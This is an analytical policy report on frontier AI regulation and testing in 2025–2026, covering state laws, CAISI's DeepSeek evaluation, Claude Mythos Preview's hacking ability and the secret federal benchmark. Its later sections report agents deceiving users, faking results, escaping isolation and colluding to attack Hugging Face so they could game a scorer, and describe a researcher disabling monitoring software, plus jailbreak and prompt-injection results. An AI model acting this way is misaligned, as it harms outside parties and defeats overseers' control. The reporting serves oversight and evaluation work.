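The California Report also clearly influenced SB 53. The bill's findings repeat several of the report's principles almost word for word, including the hope that policymakers can "protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". The timing also fits, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in July that Wiener had just proposed adding transparency requirements to SB 53. But Wiener had already tried to require safety plans in 2024, so he did not get that idea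 from the report. The report's main contribution was probably to identify a milder version that the governor would sign.

The evidence that the tests had influence is weaker. The Assembly committee's analysis cited Anthropic's blackmail experiment among its reasons for concern about loss of control, and noted that the experiment took place in a research setting. The committee had already approved the bill once, 10 to 0. The experiment may have helped members explain their votes, but nothing in the analysis suggests that it changed them.

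### What it means to hold a company to its own words

Before SB 53, a company that ignored its safety framework risked embarrassment, and perhaps a complaint that it had misled customers or investors. Now California's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

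Specific promises are easier to enforce than vague ones. Under SB 53, a delay like Anthropic's three-day lapse in testing could violate the law if the company's framework set a deadline, but not if the framework promised only to test "as appropriate." The law therefore gives companies a reason to remove numbers and dates from their frameworks, which are the details that let outsiders check compliance.

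Companies may also change their frameworks, but they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 would thus allow a company to weaken a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The company would have to disclose the change, which is a modest gain.

The law also sets no minimum standard. A company could choose a threshold for biological weapons so high that no foreseeable model would reach it, and still comply. The violations listed in the signed text are failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking one's own framework. Taking an unreasonable risk is not listed, so Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* overstates what the text allows when it describes the catastrophic risk standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate.

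The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, while the EU's maximum is at least 3%. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion. California can seek a penalty for each violation, but it would take 1,500 violations at the maximum penalty to reach that sum.

SB 53 also indirectly extends protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that an employee who saw a company release a model in breach of its own safety policy might have no protection, because the breach was not illegal. SB 53 makes such breaches illegal for large developers. California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report illegal conduct, and SB 53 preserves that protection for staff outside the small group of "covered" employees. This partly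 answers *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), which reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. SB 53 does not help the contractors who do much of the outside testing, because the amendments removed them from the new protections.

### Supporters, opponents and the September amendments

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it. Among business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it further.

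Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The company argued that without the bill, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The argument is sound, but the law would be easier for Anthropic to comply with than for a rival with no such programme.

The three business groups objected that a law about dangerous models should not depend on a developer's revenue. They cited the California Report, which had cautioned against such thresholds and given DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. This is a fair criticism of the design, though extending the law to smaller companies would have given it more opponents. The groups also argued that existing law already protected whistleblowers, that reports to the state could expose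 trade secrets and security weaknesses, and that a $1 million penalty was too much for what might be a paperwork error.

By the time they wrote this, lawmakers had made large concessions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns", including these:

| Provision | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
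| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state |
| New whistleblower protections | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Power to adjust who is covered | Attorney general could issue regulations | A state department advises the legislature |

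*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying, and the committee's own explanation supports this. Lobbying therefore explains much of what the law leaves out, but it does not explain the framework requirement, which lawmakers kept while removing stronger measures.

The loss of the audits matters most, because the California Report's approach relied on outside checks as much as on trust in companies. SB 53 requires a company to say whether it uses outside evaluators, but does not require it to use any.

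Some free-market groups that usually distrust regulation approved of SB 53. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* calls it a better first step than SB 1047 because it leaves room for experimentation, though its value will depend on how the state implements it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

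### New York, Illinois and Anthropic's proposals

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models posing certain risks and imposed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul could still negotiate changes with the bill's sponsors before signing it. Singer and Phillips-Robins expected SB 53 to help the bill's supporters, who could now argue that New York should at least match California.

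New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a lighter version of the RAISE Act in December. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that both it and SB 53 mainly require developers to disclose the basic precautions they take. The original New York bill also required outside evaluation, but after fierce opposition the signed text made it optional. California's law may therefore have helped New York pass a law while making a stricter one harder to pass, although RAISE still has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53.

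Illinois went further than California on audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the Illinois House passed it unanimously. The law uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, but it also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that companies will publish redacted summaries and give the full audits to the state. The auditors will check whether a company complies with its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

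| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Required every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For some safety staff | None, according to CSIS | Yes |

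OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. On the day the House passed it, the company published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of all three states, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Legislators had based their laws on company frameworks, so the influence now ran in both directions. OpenAI may have decided that one strict but uniform set of rules was better than several different ones. It also had little to do immediately, because most of the Illinois duties, including the audits, start in January 2028. Congress could replace the state laws before then.

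CSIS found that the strictest of the state bills it studied had failed, while more modest ones resembling industry practice had become law. Company frameworks seem to have influenced legislation partly by showing which rules the industry would accept. SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which went well beyond anything the EU considered, has not reappeared in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

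In 2025, Anthropic also published a Frontier Model Transparency Framework as a basis for federal, state or international law. It would apply only to the largest developers and mainly require disclosure. CSIS counts it among the lightest proposals in its comparison and was surprised that it alone had no security requirements for model weights. By November 2026, Anthropic was asking for considerably more. Amodei wanted audits and a limit on the speed of AI development. SB 53 contains neither, and the Illinois law requires only the audits.

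A federal law could also weaken or cancel the state ones. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets California accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents. The Trump administration has pressed for a light national framework that would replace state rules it considers burdensome, and in December 2025 it ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

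### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Early that year, the Office of Emergency Services had still not released its official incident reporting system, and companies had to use contact details on its website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers.

The most substantial study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November. It found that several risks that were hypothetical when the law passed had been documented within a year. Models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Some basic questions about the law were still open, including which companies it should cover, how much detail a framework needs, and how officials should sort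 the incident information they receive.

Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a critical first step. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two recommendations concern the parts of the law that lawmakers cut back most, namely the outside checks and the definition of a reportable incident.

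The people who worked on the study know the law unusually well, but their close ties to the policy mean they are not disinterested judges of whether it works. The lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report. Cuéllar, who helped lead that report and contributed to the new study, has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

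Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework and whether its system cards contain the required summaries. They cannot see the incident reports or the assessments of internal use, because SB 53 exempts both from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual figures on incidents, without naming the companies. By then, the Department of Technology must also give the legislature its first advice on whether to change the law's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

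## Claude Mythos and the classified US benchmark for hacking ability

The United States has no federal law like California's SB 53, but the federal government tests advanced models, and in 2026 it became much more secretive about how it does so. In September 2025, CAISI published a detailed comparison of Chinese and American models. By August 2026, the Trump administration had ordered a classified benchmark for hacking ability and was refusing to publish even the unclassified rules for using it. Much of what happened in between was a response to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview.

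### CAISI's published tests of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI released an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. The evaluation compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were private ones CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

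The widest gaps were in security. When CAISI's testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, some sent phishing emails or stole login details. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results.

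Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that these results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of three models from one company cannot support a claim about foreign AI in general. The administration had also settled its position before it had the results, since it had directed CAISI two months earlier, in the AI Action Plan, to evaluate Chinese models and publish what it found.

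CAISI published the report, so outsiders could dispute it. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called it a political attack disguised as science. Hartford builds uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the argument, but some of his points are good. Outsiders could not reproduce the private benchmarks, and CAISI tested the models for Chinese government narratives but not for American ones. Hartford also thought the report blurred the difference between DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and a downloaded model running on a company's own computers, which does not. He was wrong to say that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because it had included gpt-oss, but a comparison with Meta's Llama or France's Mistral would have helped to separate the effects of being Chinese from those of being open.

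Publication also let readers put the headline figures in context. NIST reported in its summary that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the underlying rates as 5% to 12% for DeepSeek and 2% to 3% for the American models. The jailbreaking result also needs qualifying, because people who run an open model themselves can get round its safeguards however robust they are, as CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model.

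CAISI's next major report on DeepSeek was more careful. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks that it had chosen in advance, so that it could not pick the ones that made the model look worst. To combine the results, it used a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the model's chance of solving the task, θ is its ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same logistic function that METR uses. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which every 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3^2.3), so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

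CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months. But CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed its 2025 finding and did not support Lutnick's message. The following month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer.

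### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers had fixed both by the time of the announcement. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of many unfixed flaws, which would let it prove later that it had found the flaws but would not help attackers in the meantime.

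These discoveries were made in real software, which makes them more persuasive than a test score but harder to compare across models. Anthropic also reported results on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model tries to trigger about 1,500 flaws from past software, given a description of each. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

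*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports a 73% success rate on expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden data. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. UK AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

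With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is better evidence of progress because it also counts partial successes. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it had already been given access to.

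UK AISI also measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend, though UK AISI could not tell from two models whether a faster trend had begun.

### Limited access and doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before other developers produced similar models. The programme had 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

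This decision was expensive for Anthropic, but its safety framework does not seem to have required it. None of the four thresholds in the current Responsible Scaling Policy is about hacking. Anthropic acted on test results that its framework did not tie to any particular response, as OpenAI did later that year when it decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others were close to saturation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was seven months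 ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about. There is less evidence on how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given many companies free use of an AI to look for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of them. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already chosen the relevant code, but the result suggests that part of Mythos Preview's success came from the effort put into searching.

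The code for curl, a very widely used tool for transferring data, was a harder test because its programmers had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them probably had more to do with raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

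### From the bank leaders' meeting to a cancelled signing

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks at short notice. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting themselves, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Three days later, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back Mythos "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision but had also mentioned discussions with officials, so it is unclear how much the government influenced the decision.

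On 17 April, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Dario Amodei. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the meeting suggested that relations might be improving. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and was seeking wider access to Mythos. Officials therefore wanted to use the model as well as contain it from early on.

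In May, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, that the companies supply versions with weaker safeguards for testing, and that the new agreements allow tests in classified settings.

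Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release. It invited technology executives to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying in. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on industry worries that voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American developers and let China take the lead.

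Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to President Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that Musk and Zuckerberg opposed the order, while OpenAI supported it. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

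Trump also faced opposing pressure from his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures, who had urged him days earlier to make testing of advanced models mandatory. He signed the order in private on 2 June.

BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, compared the signed text with the May draft and found two notable differences. The signed text cut the early-access period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

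### What section 3 of the order sets up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about defending the government's own computers, but Section 3 deals with new AI models. That section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to do two things.

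The agencies first had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which handles electronic espionage and protects classified systems, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

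They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model in progress is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. Because this period comes before the release to partners, the public could wait considerably longer than the 30 days that news reports usually describe.

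Suppose a company plans to give a new model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. It could give the model to the government as early as 1 September. If the NSA director found that the model was covered, officials would have September to examine it and agree with the company on which banks and utilities would get it next. If the company declined to take part, section 3 would not stop it from releasing the model to everyone on 1 September.

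The final part of section 3 bars anyone from reading the section as authorising a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The drafters evidently foresaw Sacks's objection, and the May draft already contained the same disclaimer. But the disclaimer limits only section 3, so the government keeps whatever powers it has under other laws, and it used one of them ten days later.

The order also covers fewer kinds of danger than company frameworks do. It would not cover a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless the model was also good at hacking. The order also gives CAISI a smaller role than the AI Action Plan did, which had put it in charge of testing for national security risks. Section 3 does not name CAISI, and its parent agency, NIST, is only one of those to be consulted.

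### The June export order and the August framework

Anthropic released two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off worldwide. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), by five Democratic senators, describes what followed. The department gave no public reason at first, and the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak. After private talks, selected partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the order on 30 June. Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project during UK AISI's tests in July.

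Other developers cooperated without a public order. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration and released it on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government a specialised cybersecurity model before release. The framework was due on 1 August, so all of this happened before there were any agreed rules. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, infers that companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying, and the June order gave them good reason to think so.

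The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but would stay private. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a meeting about the framework on 4 August. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but people quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the companies had not yet seen the details.

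Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the framework's details, and that nobody would say whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. UK AISI might therefore have to wait behind the American government for models it used to test early.

Little is publicly known about how the framework has worked since. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported on 3 September that federal agencies had been sued over the secrecy. A week later, the White House had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its own highest rating for hacking ability, but the order does not require anyone to disclose whether the NSA considers such a model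 covered.

### Whether the rules should be secret

A column in Semafor argued that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so testing mainly benefits the government by giving it a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which any government would want to keep to itself. Secrecy also keeps the benchmark's questions out of training data and makes it harder for a company to aim for a score just below the threshold. A realistic hacking test may also contain material that would help criminals.

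These reasons for secrecy apply to the questions and perhaps to the threshold, but they don't explain why the government should hide who may take part, how it chooses partners, how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

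De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, and proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the government published the encryption key length above which a product needed approval, so companies could work out their obligations, but it kept its assessment methods classified. Hacking ability is harder to handle this way because, unlike key length, it isn't fixed by the design and depends on how testers prompt the model and how much computing power they let it use. De Mooy suggests a public screen, based on computing power or ability, that would tell developers when to expect a review, with classified tests behind it. This seems workable, since the EU uses training compute in much the same way, and a screen that flags too many models does little harm if the result is only a closer look.

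Another objection, raised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch mistakes. The federation wants research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to assess the standard. They have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, which is an advantage over several of the private evaluators. However, they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency.

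The choice of trusted partners worries the companies that were left out. A bank or security firm with early access can repair its systems before its competitors can, and no public criteria govern who gets that access. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, conceded that it gives officials a way to pick winners. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller AI developers complained too. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee the most advanced models "where it can be seen and questioned".

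The senators argued that customers may choose a Chinese model if they fear that an American one could suddenly become unavailable. They wrote in the letter that the share price of one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the June order. They also noted that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help with the forensic work. The share price is weak evidence, since it could have risen for other reasons, but the second example shows a real drawback of safeguards that cannot tell a defender from an attacker.

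Secrecy also prevents the kind of outside criticism that CAISI's DeepSeek report received. If the NSA's benchmark has similar weaknesses, only people with a security clearance can find them, and a developer that disagrees with the result may be unable to explain why in public.

### What moved the administration

There is fairly good evidence that Mythos prompted the administration to act. The bank leaders' meeting was on the day of Anthropic's announcement, and Hassett publicly connected the two that week. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention reports that Bessent gained an "outsized" role in AI policy after Mythos, which may explain why the order gives the Treasury a leading part in cybersecurity. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) also traces the draft to concern about systems like Mythos.

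The content of the order fits this account. A year earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had added safeguards because of biological risks, yet section 3 deals only with hacking, the ability that Mythos had just demonstrated. If the government had wanted to supervise AI in general, or to respond to voters who distrust it, it would more likely have issued a broader order, like the mandatory testing that Bannon's group requested. But the order does not name Mythos or any test result, and the government was already testing models through CAISI. Mythos explains the urgency, the focus on hacking and the NSA's new role better than it explains the idea of testing before release.

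The effect of lobbying is unusually easy to measure because both versions of the text became public. Lobbying delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the review period by 60 days, but left the classified benchmark and the NSA's authority in place. The voluntary approach was already in the draft before Sacks called, so the last-minute calls did not produce it, though earlier lobbying may have helped.

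Rivalry with China mostly pushed policy towards lighter rules. Trump cited it as his reason for postponing the order, and it was the main reason for testing DeepSeek. It may also have made officials keener to get Mythos themselves. Section 2 of the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models for defence, where appropriate, so the administration wanted to spread these abilities among American defenders as well as delay their release.

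On the public record, officials first acted on Anthropic's description of its own model, though they may have had private results from CAISI or the NSA. UK AISI published its evaluation after the announcement, and Epoch AI's analysis came out nine days after Trump signed the order. This later evidence largely supported Anthropic's description of the model's ability to exploit flaws, but left more doubt about its ability to find them.

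The June export order is harder to judge. If a jailbreak finding was the reason for it, a test result led to every user losing access to two leading models for more than two weeks, a bigger effect than any earlier benchmark had. But the government has not published the finding, and it was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got a negotiated delay the same month, and without the test results, outsiders can't tell whether the models were treated differently because they posed different risks.

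## Outside evaluators and the White House accord of September 2026

Safety frameworks let developers judge their own models, and the classified federal benchmark puts an intelligence agency in charge. During 2026, the nonprofit METR tried another approach. Its researchers examined models and records inside the companies and published as much as the companies allowed. In September, President Trump endorsed outside evaluation in an accord with six technology companies, although his administration had long distrusted the groups best placed to do it.

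### METR's access to four companies' internal models

The first investigation covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies also shared private information about how their staff used and monitored AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May, assesses whether those agents could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

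METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. It assessed means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, skills a rogue agent would need.

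To assess the agents' motives, METR collected incidents from system cards, companies' private reports and its own tests. Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

To study models' opportunity to misbehave, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a rogue model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But today's models have to do their hardest thinking in writing, where a monitor can read it. Anthropic's monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes.

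METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months. The finding about large deployments also depends on models continuing to reason in readable text, so it could stop being true if developers start building models that reason differently.

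A system card describes one model at the time of its release, whereas this exercise assessed whole companies, including models that the public could not use. In return for that access, METR accepted some weak terms. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could remove private details, and METR disclosed only the removals it considered highly relevant to the conclusions. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor central. One reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, though some had that right under earlier agreements.

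The same month, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of models automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to update the public text to reflect changes that METR had anticipated in its revised review. An outside reviewer may therefore be able to influence how a company argues its case, which is easier than changing what the company does.

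### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Within days, hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the exercise. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study what the agents had done and why.

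METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. They assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

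The agents achieved things together that none could have managed alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Anthropic's blackmail tests and UK AISI's replays each followed a single agent, so they could not have revealed this kind of cooperation. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so this was not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense. But hundreds of agents pursued an unauthorised project for days, less than two months after METR warned that such things would become more plausible.

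The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they asked about gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI responded. METR could therefore describe what the agents under investigation did, but not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

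OpenAI could also redact any private information, and it limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR admits that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected its decisions about drafting and redactions. Any group that investigates by invitation has the same problem, because developers may stop inviting it after a harsh report.

METR later asked for stronger terms. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents defied users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

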